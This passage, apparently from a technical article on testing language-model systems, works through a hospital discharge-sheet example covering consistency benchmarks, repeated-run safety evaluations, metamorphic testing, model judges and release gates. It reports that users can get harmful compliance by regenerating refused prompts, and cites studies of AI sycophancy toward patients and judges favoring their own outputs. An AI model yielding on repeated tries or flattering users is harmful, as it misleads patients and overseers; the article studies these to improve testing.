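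The 72 percent depends on the attempts being independent. Two discharge programs could both score 98 percent on a single try but fail in different ways. In the first, every patient's sheet has a 2 percent chance of being wrong each time the program drafts it. In the second, 98 patients in 100 always get a correct sheet and the other two always get a wrong one. If each program drafts every patient's sheet 16 times, the first gets all 16 right for 72 percent of patients and the second for 98 percent. Both harm the same number of people when each patient gets one sheet, even though the second looks more reliable. The second is also harder to test, because repeating the test on the 98 good records will never reveal the problem.

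### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind released a benchmark in November 2026 that measures consistency on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts, such as counting the pictured coffee mugs that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in 136 families of four. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each family has one seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic. A model attempts each prompt four times and gets credit for a family only if all 16 answers are right.

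The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of prompts correctly on a single try but averaged 85.8 percent on the family measure. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8 percent on single tries and 92.4 percent on families. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7 percent on families, and the weakest model scored 18.6 percent. The top five all scored 100 percent on the corresponding measure that allows four attempts and counts the best, so lack of ability does not explain their lower family scores.

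The top scores are higher than independent errors would give. If Astra's errors were independent, its 97.8 percent accuracy per answer would produce 16 correct answers in a row for only 70 percent of families, but it achieved this for 92.4 percent. Its errors must therefore cluster. If they all fell in the 7.6 percent of families that it failed, about 29 percent of its answers in those families were wrong. That puts Astra between the two imaginary discharge programs, because its errors are concentrated in certain questions but don't occur on every attempt.

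These scores are not failure rates in use, because the questions were selected in a way that will produce more errors than ordinary requests of the same difficulty. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five earlier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also looked for questions on which a failure would seem absurd. Faisal reports that the human raters averaged 90.8 percent on a single attempt, even though a question stayed in the set only if at least three of four raters got it right.

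Most of the exam is also unlike the hospital's task. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, counts 79 families that combine text with an image and 57 that use text alone, and Kelly and colleagues attribute 73 percent of the wrong answers to visual perception. A program that copies a dose from a written record should do better. More generally, the exam shows that systems with a single-try score of 97 percent can differ widely in consistency, so a buyer who needs consistency has to measure it separately.

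### What a single test run misses

Larsen measured how often one run gives a misleading result for a prompt. Larsen ran each of the 876 prompts, all harmful requests that a model should refuse, 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. A second model labeled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label varied across the 20 runs for 32 percent of the prompts. A single run's label differed from the most common one for about 7.5 percent of them.

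| Runs per prompt | Agreement with the 20-run verdict |
|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% |
| 3 | 95.1% |
| 5 | 96.3% |
| 10 | 97.8% |

The figures mix temperatures from 0 to 1. When Larsen used the five runs at each temperature as the reference for that temperature, a single run agreed with the reference 98.7 percent of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3 percent at temperature 1. The runs being tested were also part of the reference, which raises all these percentages somewhat.

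Agreement with the most common label is too lenient a target for safety-critical use. One request for harmful instructions in Larsen's data got 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full answers. The most common label, "partial", omits the 8 times the model fully complied. Similarly, if a hospital's program doubled the dose in 3 of 20 drafts, it would not help the hospital to know that most drafts were right. The hospital should log the proportion of drafts that fail for each record, along with the most severe failure.

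People can also repeat a request until they get the answer they want, in which case pass@k measures the danger. Larsen estimated that it would take a median of two tries to get the model to comply, across the 454 combinations of model and prompt in which it complied at least once. A discharge program with a "regenerate" button has a milder version of this problem, since a hurried user may press it until the sheet looks the way they expected.

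Instability varied widely by topic. Larsen calls a request unstable if fewer than 16 of 20 runs agree. By that definition, 89 percent of the 112 requests about copyrighted material were unstable, while none of the 15 about self-harm were. Larsen attributes the difference to training giving clear guidance on self-harm and much less on where copyright violations begin. The four models in the study have only 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to the leading models. But the pattern suggests that testers should prioritize repeat runs for cases near a boundary, such as a record that gives a dose "as needed", over cases with one obvious answer.

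Some of the measured variation came from the grader, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Qwen gave five identical replies at temperature zero for 154 prompts, but the grader labeled those replies inconsistently for 9 of the prompts. When a pass turns into a failure, a tester therefore needs to compare the two texts before attributing the change to the system under test.

### How many repeats, and on how many cases

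Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, borrowed an idea from electronics, where engineers run components under heat and vibration to reveal failures sooner. Broadwater ran about 90 prompts from 18 risk categories on four models at temperature zero, first 3 times each and then 100 times each. With 3 runs, the models' average safety scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.99, and many prompts showed no failures. With 100 runs, every model had fewer failure-free prompts, and failures appeared in many more categories.

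Part of that result follows from arithmetic, because extra runs can only add failures to a prompt's record. If the hospital's model doubles the dose in one draft out of a hundred for a certain record, three runs will miss the error 97 percent of the time, and 100 runs will miss it 37 percent of the time. Broadwater found that estimated failure rates stabilized after roughly 20 to 50 runs per prompt. That is enough to estimate the rate of a common failure, but 50 runs would still miss the hospital's error 61 percent of the time.

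Repeats also compete with new test cases for the same budget. Suppose a tester can afford $N$ runs and spreads them over different records with $r$ runs on each. If failure rates differ between records with variance $\sigma_b^2$, and the average variance between runs on one record is $\sigma_w^2$, the variance of the estimated overall failure rate is

$$\frac{r\,\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}{N}$$

This is smallest when $r = 1$. To learn how often the program fails overall, the hospital should use as many different records as it can and run each one once. Repeats are worth their cost when good test records are scarce, or when the hospital needs to know which records give unstable results. They also help after a failure. Twenty more runs on the same record will show whether the doubled dose was a rare draw or something that happens every time. (How many runs it takes to support a claim that failures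 are very rare is a separate calculation.)

### Wordings that mean the same

Conventional programs often start by converting inputs that mean the same thing to one form. If the hospital's code turns "once daily", "1x/day" and "every 24 hours" into the number 1, every later step treats them identically, and a tester can confirm this by reading the code.

A language model receives each wording as a different series of tokens and computes a new set of probabilities from it. Training on many examples tends to make the probabilities similar for wordings with the same meaning, but no rule in the program requires this. Irrelevant differences can also affect the output, such as the order of the medicines or a long note about parking before the dose.

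Humanity's First Exam includes this kind of variation but does not isolate it. A model can miss a family by failing one variation consistently or all four occasionally, and the family score is the same. Some variations also change the objects in the question, not just the wording. To separate the causes, a tester would run each wording several times and compare the failure rates. If "once daily" fails in 0 of 50 drafts and "1x/day" in 10 of 50, the wording is the problem and a fixed seed won't solve it.

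The most dependable remedy is to reduce the number of wordings that reach the model. The hospital can have ordinary code read the frequency from a structured field and put it into the prompt in a standard form. This works for doses and dates but not for a doctor's free-text explanation of why the patient should stop a medicine if they feel dizzy, so the hospital still has to test the wordings that doctors use.

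### Would a deterministic model solve the problem?

Engineers can make a model on their own servers deterministic, or very nearly so. This doesn't mean that ordinary tests would then provide the same assurance as they do for ordinary code, although many engineers at first assume it does.

When a conventional program correctly handles one transferred patient with a once-daily medicine, a tester can expect it to handle the next such patient correctly, because the tester can see from the code that both go through the same table entry. Determinism alone ensures only that the first patient's result will be the same if the test is rerun. A deterministic language model also repeats its results, but testers can't read its structure to justify extending a result to other patients. If the next patient has a longer name or another medicine listed first, the model computes different scores, and the earlier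 pass is only weak evidence about the new result.

Determinism also does not change the error rate. Suppose the hospital keeps sampling at the invented probabilities used earlier, with "twice" at 1 percent, but derives the seed from each patient's record number. Regenerating a sheet now reproduces the same text, including any errors, and about one sheet in a hundred still doubles the dose.

Setting the temperature to zero makes a model more accurate when the correct token is the most likely one, and less accurate when it isn't. Published results show that consistency and correctness can change independently. Across the four models Larsen tested, the average share of prompts whose label changed between seeds fell from 19.4 percent at temperature 1 to 7.8 percent at zero. But when Broadwater compared four models at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 0.8, the failure rates of three hardly changed. The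 fourth, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B, failed about 8 percent of the time at zero and only about 3 percent at 0.8, so a team that chose zero without measuring would have had more than twice as many failures as at 0.8. Most of the model's failures at zero were gibberish, which made up 6.1 percent of its replies.

Another drawback of full determinism is that repeated runs of the same prompt always give the same answer. Kalai and colleagues' method of abstaining when two answers are inconsistent would therefore never trigger, and a majority vote over several runs would add no information. Teams that want to use inconsistency as a signal in a deterministic system have to vary the wording or the seed on purpose.

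A repeatable system is still useful, even if nobody can assume that it will handle untested records correctly. After an incident, investigators can reproduce the exact sheet that the patient received, and programmers can confirm that a change fixed that case. If the old and new versions produce different text for the same record, the difference must come from the change, so a simple text comparison can identify the sheets that need review.

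### Pinned versions and silent updates

Regression testing depends on knowing what changed, so engineers pin components, which means fixing the exact version of each one that the program uses. In ordinary software, these components are libraries. For the discharge program, engineers also have to pin the model version, the sampling settings, the full text of the prompt, and any drug leaflets or guidelines that the program retrieves and adds to the prompt. Changing a single leaflet can change the sheet as much as rewriting the prompt, because the model processes both as one text.

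Commey recommends keeping prompts and test cases under version control together, with 50 to 200 cases that are quick enough to run at every change. Commey fixed the model file, operating system, type of computer, temperature and prompts, but still lists the serving software version and hardware state as things that could alter the outputs.

With a hosted model, the supplier controls some of the items on the list. If the supplier offers dated version names and keeps to them, it won't replace the hospital's model with a new one under the same name. The serving software may still change, however, and suppliers eventually retire old versions. The hospital then has to move to a new model on the supplier's schedule, so it needs a test suite to run on the replacement well before the deadline. Pinning can also delay improvements, because a pinned model keeps its known errors.

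### Prompt edits that help one task and harm another

The hospital's own edits need the same care. In Commey's experiment, the generic rules that cut Qwen 2.5's passes on answers with citations from 26 to 9 had quite different effects elsewhere. The figures are passes out of 30, before and after the edit:

| Task | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting data in a strict format | 4 → 22 | 0 → 2 |
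| Answering from documents with citations | 26 → 9 | 19 → 22 |
| Following format instructions | 20 → 17 | 20 → 20 |

If a team had tested only data extraction on Qwen 2.5, this edit would have looked like a clear improvement, and testing it on Llama 3 before deploying it on Qwen would have given no warning of a problem. The falls in the citation task don't all mean wrong answers, because the automatic checks looked for citation markers as well as expected words, so a correct answer without its citation counted as a failure.

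Commey also tried general guidance that explicitly told the model to keep to each task's required format and sources. Llama 3 still fell from 19 to 16 passes on the citation task. With 30 cases and one run per case, a drop of three could easily be due to chance, but the fall from 26 to 9 is much too large for that.

The conventional rule that every regression test must pass before release is hard to apply to generated text. If each of 100 test cases passes 98 percent of the time, independently, a version that is no worse than the last one will pass the whole suite only 13 percent of the time. Developers who keep hitting such failures tend to rerun the failed cases until they pass, but this shows only that the system can get each case right once, not that it does so every time. A case that fails half the time will pass at least once in three tries 87.5 percent of the time.

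A better method is to run both versions on the same cases and compare their failure rates. Detecting a small change requires a large test suite. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the pass rate from 98 to 95 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level, the hospital would need about 590 separate records for each version, or fewer if it compares the two versions record by record. For a drop from 98 to 90 percent, about 140 per version would be enough.

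### Automated release gates

A release gate is a program that runs the test suite on each new version and decides whether the version may go out. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, describes one for a marketing assistant made of several cooperating agents. The gate measures five things, and each has a threshold:

| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Tasks completed without a detected problem | At least 80% |
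| Research conversations in which the system keeps the earlier context | At least 90% |
| Response time that 95% of replies stay under | Less than 15 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% |
| Answers needing a source that cite one | At least 80% |

A version that meets all five thresholds is released. The gate rejects a version if any score is below 70 percent of its threshold, and the engineers decide on the rest.

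Over four weeks and more than 20 internal releases, Maiorano ran the gate 38 times. It approved 36 runs and rejected two. Both rejected runs had a task success rate of 100 percent, but only half of the answers that needed a source cited one. Maiorano calculated that both versions would have passed ordinary automated tests, and also a gate that measured only task success and speed. This is good evidence for measuring severe kinds of failure separately, since a system can have a perfect overall success rate and still fail often in one of these ways.

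The study is weaker evidence that gates catch regressions. The two rejections were the first two runs in the series, so the gate found an existing weakness in the system, not a decline from a good version. The study also used the gate's own scores to class those versions as severe failures, which makes the comparison with simpler gates partly circular. Task success drifted down during the study as the test suite grew from 59 to 133 cases. Maiorano attributes this to the harder tests, but ruling out a real decline would require running an old version on the new cases.

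Maiorano's thresholds would be far too loose for the hospital. A gate that requires 95 percent on safety tests will pass a version that fails one in twenty. Maiorano suggests at least 99 percent for healthcare, but even then a doubled dose and a clumsy warning carry the same weight if both count as safety failures. A hospital could instead set a threshold for minor errors and block the release after any wrong dose until someone has investigated it. The investigation should include repeated runs of that record on both the old and new versions, because a single wrong dose in several hundred drafts might be a rare error that the old version would also have produced.

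Repeating tests takes a manageable amount of time. Each added test lengthened a run of Maiorano's gate by about six seconds, and the full suite of 133 tests took about 13 minutes. Running every test ten times would take a little over two hours, which is too slow for every small edit but reasonable overnight or before a release.

A gate of this kind runs only when the hospital's developers change something, so it does not run if the supplier changes the model without notice. As part of its monitoring after release, the hospital therefore also needs to run a fixed set of records on a schedule and compare the failure rates with earlier ones. If the system is pinned and deterministic, one changed character in those outputs is enough to trigger an alert. An ordinary hosted model's wording will vary anyway, so the hospital has to check whether the dose and frequency are still right.

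## Who decides whether an output is right

A program can check the dose and frequency in a draft by comparing them with the patient's record. But no record contains the right wording for an explanation of when to stop a medicine, or a list of everything the sheet should mention. Testers also need a test oracle, which is a way to decide whether an output is right, for those parts. Engineers call the difficulty of getting a reliable one the oracle problem.

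### An old problem

Judging whether a program's output is right was a problem decades before language models. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term "test oracle", for whatever makes that judgment, to a 1978 work by William Howden. Engineers often write a program because they don't know the answer, for instance to simulate how a new wing will behave in turbulence. In other cases, someone could work out the right answer, but the program produces far more output than anyone can check.

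Barr and colleagues found 694 publications on test oracles from 1978 to 2012. Of these, 317 covered oracles based on a formal specification, and 245 covered oracles based on other evidence, such as an earlier version of the program. Another 76 covered oracles that detect only obvious failures such as crashes, and 56 dealt with cases in which no automated oracle was available and a person had to decide whether the output was right.

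An oracle can wrongly pass a bad output, which *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls a miss, or wrongly fail a good one, which the paper calls a false alarm. At the hospital, a miss can send a patient home with a doubled dose, while a false alarm wastes staff time. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if it never misses and complete if it never raises a false alarm, and note that in general an oracle cannot be both.

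The oracles available for generated text differ in what people have to supply and in what they miss:

| Oracle | What people supply | A mistake it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The right value for each record | Anything outside the compared values, such as a missing allergy |
| Reference answer | An expert's answer for each record | "Twice" instead of "once" in an otherwise similar text |
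| Metamorphic relation | One rule for any number of records | The same error in both drafts |
| Model judge | Written criteria, and human verdicts to test the judge | Errors that the judge doesn't recognize |
| Expert panel | Several specialists' time for each draft | Rare errors, because a panel can read only a small sample |

### Exact matches and reference answers

Exact matching is the easiest test oracle to use when the correct value is already in a database. It catches every dose or frequency that differs from the stored value, but it doesn't work for free text.

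For free text, an expert can write a reference answer for each test record, and a program then measures how similar the generated text is to it. The simplest measures count shared words, so a wrong answer can score higher than a correct one. If the reference is "Take 5 mg once daily", the wrong instruction "Take 5 mg twice daily" shares four of its five words, while the correct instruction "Take one 5 mg dose every day" shares only three. Newer measures use a small neural network to compare meanings, but they still produce a single number, which one wrong word may hardly change.

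Reference answers also take a lot of work to produce because each one covers only one record. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) argues that failures of language models can be so sparse and subtle that finding them may take millions of inputs, far more than people can label. The reference answers can also be wrong, as some were in the physics study.

### Metamorphic relations

Metamorphic testing compares outputs with each other, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer. A metamorphic relation is a rule about how outputs should change, or stay the same, when the tester changes the input in a known way. For example, a tester who doesn't know the square of 7,391 still knows that −7,391 must have the same square. T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed the method in 1998.

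On the discharge sheet, a suitable relation is that reordering the patient's history must not change the dose. The test has four steps:

1. Take a record $x_1$ whose history lists high blood pressure, a knee operation and asthma, with a prescription for 5 mg once daily.
2. Reverse the order of the history to make a second record, $x_2$, and leave the prescription alone.
3. Have the program $f$ draft a sheet from each record.
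4. Extract the dose and frequency, $d$, from both sheets and compare them.

$$x_2 = \mathrm{reorder}(x_1) \ \Rightarrow\ d(f(x_1)) = d(f(x_2))$$

Suppose a model drafts two sheets from the same record, with the history in a different order each time. If one has "once daily" and the other "twice daily", the tester knows that at least one is wrong without looking up the prescription. The reordering may not be the cause, though. If the model writes "twice" at random in 1 percent of drafts, about 2 percent of pairs will differ even when the order stays the same. To find out whether the order matters, the tester has to generate repeated drafts from both versions.

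The relation misses any error that occurs in both drafts. A program that printed "twice daily" for everyone would always pass. A second relation would catch this program by requiring the frequency on the sheet to change when the tester changes the prescription from once to twice daily.

Some relations only look valid. Shuffling all the entries in the record can change its meaning, even though reordering the diagnoses does not. If two undated entries read "started on 10 mg" and "reduced to 5 mg", only their order shows that the current dose is 5 mg. After the shuffle, a sheet with 10 mg is a reasonable reading of the record, so the test raises a false alarm. The tester has to limit the relation to diagnoses or to entries with dates.

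The form of the output can also affect whether a relation is valid. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* gives the example of a program that labels film reviews as positive, neutral or negative. Replacing "good" with "excellent" in a review should not change the label. If the program gives a numerical score instead, the stronger word may rightly raise it.

### Half a million metamorphic tests

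The largest study of the method on language models is Cho, Ruberto and Terragni's *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025). They collected 191 relations from earlier publications and applied 36 of them to GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. The tasks were answering questions about a passage, classifying sentiment, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and identifying how two things in a text are related. Across 561,267 test executions, the outputs violated the relation being tested 18 percent of the time on average, and the rate for individual relations ranged from 0 to 80 percent.

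*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) gives an example from a later model, GPT-4o. The testers showed the model a passage explaining that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque, and asked which features glaciers form. The model correctly answered "unknown", but when they added random spaces to the input, it answered "cirque".

The researchers checked more than 900 of the violations by hand (the paper gives both 937 and 967) and judged 62 percent to be real faults and the rest false alarms. The false alarm rate ranged from 0 to 70 percent, depending on the relation and the task. The most common cause was a change to the input that altered its meaning, such as a simulated typing error that turned "capital" into "apitpul". Other false alarms occurred because the program treated two correct answers as different, such as "son" and "successor" for how Charles I and Charles II were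 related.

The tests also missed most wrong answers. The researchers used datasets with known answers, so they could check the original outputs too. The original output was wrong but the relation still held in about 27 percent of tests, while the output was wrong and the relation failed in 10 percent. The relations therefore caught about 10 of every 37 wrong answers. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the check against known answers also rejected some valid alternative answers.

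All three models are old, and newer ones should violate fewer relations. Newer models won't reduce the false alarms caused by badly changed inputs, so these may make up a larger share of violations. Terragni recommends starting with five to ten relations chosen for the system and tracking how the violation rate changes over time. False alarms matter less when tracking changes. If the rate doubles after a prompt edit, the hospital has a reason to investigate even if a third of the violations are false alarms.

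### How a model judge works

A model judge is a language model that grades another model's output. To check the discharge sheets for allergies, a tester writes a prompt with the patient's record, the draft sheet and a criterion, such as "The sheet must mention every allergy in the record." The prompt asks for a pass or fail verdict with a short reason. Ordinary code then reads the verdict and adds it to the test results.

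An LLM judge can accept correct rewordings and search for omissions, and it costs far less than a specialist. In Li, Akhtar and colleagues' *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), 42 of 49 studies had the judge grade one output at a time, and 7 had it choose the better of two.

The term "model judge" describes how a verdict is reached but not why anyone should trust it. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, suggest asking what one would point to to defend the verdict. If the judge fails a sheet for omitting an allergy, the hospital can point to the record. If it fails a sheet for lacking "important safety advice", the only basis may be what the judge learned in training. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies that used language models to help test software, and just over half reached their verdicts without any specification.

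### Position, length and self-preference

LLM judges have several known biases. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines position bias as favoring a response because of its place in the order, and self-preference as favoring the judge's own outputs over other models'. Length bias is a preference for longer responses regardless of quality.

Position bias is the easiest to avoid. A tester can have the judge grade each output separately, or show it each pair in both orders and discard verdicts that change with the order.

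A judge with length bias would favor a discharge sheet that lists every known side effect. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of the five judges it tested preferred longer responses, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. When the longer response was more complete, all five usually chose it, with accuracies from 88 to 100 percent. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a test of judges that handle both text and images, found them even more vulnerable to length bias than to position bias.

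In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), clinical specialists and three model judges compared the same AI answers to real clinical questions. The study scored how closely each model's ranking matched the specialists' ranking, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relationship and −1 the reverse order. GPT-5.5 scored −0.2, largely because it strongly favored its own answers, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.27 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.47. The model judges generally agreed with the specialists on which tool was best, but not on the rest of the order.

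Of the 49 medical studies in Li and colleagues' review, 36 did not test for any bias, and 13 involved no human experts.

### How well judges match clinicians

Model judges do well on narrow questions. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians and a panel of three model judges read 95 simulated emergency consultations and decided whether the AI had given in to the patient. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.957 between the panel's majority verdict and one physician, 0.936 between the majority verdict and the other physician, and 0.936 between the two physicians. But the panel never used the label for avoiding the question, which one physician applied to 5 percent of the consultations and the other to 11 percent. A judge can therefore score high overall and still fail to recognize a rare category, which may be the one that matters in safety-critical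 use.

Omissions are much harder to detect. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges could find medical answers that left out something a patient needed for safety, using two datasets and three models, including GPT-5 Mini. The main measure was the chance that a judge rates a random complete answer above a random incomplete one. The judges scored between 0.49 and 0.66, where guessing scores 0.5. To catch 90 percent of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have to read at least 90 percent of all the answers.

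Adding worked examples to the prompt made the judges flag more answers but did not help them tell good answers from bad ones. Even when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6 percent of the time. In one case, the clinician's reason was a missing warning about weights that could drop on the patient's abdomen, while the judge's was missing warnings about conditions such as preeclampsia.

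GPT-5 Mini was the strongest of the three models and is now more than a year old, so current judges may do better. The task was also harder than checking a discharge sheet against a record, because the judges had no list of what the answer should contain. But a hospital that wants to use a judge to find omissions should test it on omissions rather than rely on its score for another criterion. *AI Consilium* (2026) makes the same recommendation and cites a comparison in which the best of five judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria.

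The choice of judge can also change a study's conclusion. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had three small models check, among other things, whether medical answers advised seeing a doctor. The judges' average kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.118. On the same set of answers, one judge found significantly more advice to see a doctor when the patient gave few details, and another found significantly less. Using several judges exposes such conflicts but doesn't always improve the verdict, because judges are often wrong about the same items (*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, 2026).

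### A judge can be consistently wrong

A judge that gives the same verdicts twice can still be wrong, though testers sometimes take identical verdicts as a sign of accuracy. An exam-grading study, *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026), shows why this is a mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 graded handwritten computer graphics exams, each worth 20 marks. It graded 15 of the papers twice, a week apart, with the same marking scheme. The two sets of totals had an intraclass correlation of 0.96, where 1 means identical marks.

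Both sets of marks were higher than the human grader's, the first by an average of 1.18 marks and the second by 1.36. In a separate sample of 20 papers, the AI's marks were 0.68 higher. AlGhamdi had corrected some human and AI marks in that sample after comparing them, which may partly explain the smaller gap. In several cases, the AI gave credit for the right keywords when the student had shown no understanding of the concept. The only human grader was AlGhamdi, who taught the course, so the study can't show whether other teachers would have been as strict.

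The hospital could remove some random errors by running the judge five times and taking the majority verdict. But if the judge accepts any sheet that contains the word "allergy", it will accept a sheet with the wrong allergy all five times. The hospital can find this kind of error only by comparing the judge's verdicts with human ones.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

If the hospital knows how often its judge is wrong, it can correct the failure rate that the judge reports. It needs two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of bad drafts that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of good drafts that it passes. The judge flags some real errors and some good drafts, so

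$$\text{observed rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true rate} + (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-\text{true rate})$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to model judges.

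Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 98 percent, and one draft in a thousand has a wrong dose. For 100,000 drafts, the expected results are:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Right dose | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,088 | 97,912 | 100,000 |

The judge flags about 2.1 percent of drafts, roughly 21 times the true error rate, and only 90 of the 2,088 flags, or about 4 percent, are real. The formula recovers the true rate: (0.02088 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.001. But it doesn't show which flags are real, so someone still has to read all 2,088 drafts to find the 90. (The same problem affects a judge that blocks drafts before patients receive them.)

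The correction also becomes unreliable when errors are this rare. If the hospital estimated the specificity at 97.9 percent instead of 98, the formula would give a negative error rate. At 98.1 percent, it would give 0.21 percent, twice the true rate. To measure the specificity to within 0.1 percentage points, people would have to check about 75,000 good drafts. With that many human verdicts, the hospital could measure the error rate more precisely by counting the errors directly, to within about 0.02 points.

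The method works better for common problems. In an example from Lee and colleagues where a mediocre judge's measured rate is 30 percent, about 200 human-checked cases narrow the corrected estimate to a range of 10 percentage points. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 87.1 percent and a specificity of 96.8 percent on 164 pairs labeled by people, and the researchers used these figures to correct the estimate for 65,704 pairs. They note that this assumes the model is equally accurate on all of them.

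An LLM judge's measured accuracy can stop being valid when the model under test changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured judges by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. The formula that corrects for a judge's errors divides by this number, so a low score magnifies any error in the correction. In one comparison, using the same correction for both models produced a confident result in favor of the worse one. A hospital that replaces its model therefore has to measure its judge again on the new model's drafts.

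### When experts disagree

All these measurements use human verdicts as the standard, usually from a panel of experts. Each expert reads the output and its source without seeing the others' verdicts, and a rule agreed in advance, such as a majority vote, settles disagreements. Experts can notice problems that nobody thought to put in the criteria, but they are slow. If two physicians each spend five minutes on a discharge sheet, 1,000 sheets take them about 167 hours in total, and at the error rate above, they would see about one wrong dose.

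People often object that experts disagree too much for a judge to be reasonably expected to match them. Li and colleagues report figures that support this. On HealthBench, a large set of health conversations, physicians agreed with each other at rates of 0.57 to 0.73 on a scale up to 1, and models agreed with physicians at rates of 0.57 to 0.71. On another benchmark, MedHELM, a group of model judges agreed with clinicians slightly more than clinicians agreed with each other (0.47 against 0.43). *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) found that a group of model judges came closer to the original expert panels' scores than a second human panel did, although the second panel rescored only 30 cases.

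These figures are a good reason not to treat one physician's verdict as the truth. They don't show that a model judge can replace the physicians, because equal agreement can come from different kinds of error. Averaging a panel's verdicts cancels much of the error when some physicians are too strict and others too lenient, but averaging a judge's verdicts doesn't help if it is always too lenient. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four model judges were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians on 50 medical answers. Part of that gap comes from disagreement between the clinicians, but all four judges erred toward leniency, which can hide failures.

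The reported level of agreement also depends on how researchers count it. If two of three experts fail a sheet and the judge passes it, the judge agrees with one expert but not with the majority. A study that counts a match with any single expert will therefore usually report higher agreement than one that requires a match with the majority.

How much reviewers disagree also depends on the question. The physicians in *SycoEval-EM* agreed almost perfectly about whether the AI had given in. Two pharmacists would rarely disagree about whether "twice daily" matches a record that has "once daily", but they might well disagree about whether a sheet is "complete". A written rubric can replace some broad questions with specific ones. For example, reviewers can check whether the sheet includes the penicillin allergy, the medicine to stop and a telephone number, instead of judging whether it is complete.

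The evidence on whether rubrics help is mixed. AlGhamdi describes an earlier study in which ChatGPT-4 graded medical students' answers up to 0.47 points too high on a five-point scale, until the researchers gave it a rubric for each question. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) suggests that broad criteria and a ten-point scale may explain why judges in one mental health study hardly agreed with people. But AlGhamdi's own AI grader was still too generous with a detailed marking scheme. In one of DeLucia and colleagues' datasets, a model wrote a checklist for each question, and judges using the checklists did no better than chance. A rubric probably helps most when it comes from someone who knows what the answer must contain.

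The other common safeguard is an audit, in which experts regularly check a random subset of the judge's verdicts. The subset has to include drafts that passed, because reading only flagged drafts would show the experts how many flags are false but nothing about the errors the judge missed. Even with passed drafts included, rare errors are hard to find. In the example above, only 10 of the 97,912 drafts that passed had a wrong dose, so an audit of 1,000 of them would probably find none.

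Testers can measure sensitivity with less work by planting errors. They take several hundred correct drafts, change "once" to "twice" or delete an allergy, and count how many altered drafts the judge flags. Mughal and Bilal found that researchers more often judge an oracle by how closely it resembles a known one than by whether it catches planted faults. Planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones a model makes, so the hospital should add every real error it finds to the set.

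## Assertions on generated text

Expert panels can read only a few discharge sheets, and model judges make mistakes. Ordinary code can use assertions to check every sheet for some kinds of error. An assertion is a condition that an output must meet before a program accepts it.

In conventional code, programmers use assertions to guard against their own mistakes. A function that divides a day's medicine into doses might begin with `assert times_per_day > 0`. If a bug elsewhere sets the number to zero, Python raises an error at that line and normally stops the program before the bad value spreads. The technique is nearly as old as programming. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) cites versions by Herman Goldstine and others in 1947 and Alan Turing in 1949.

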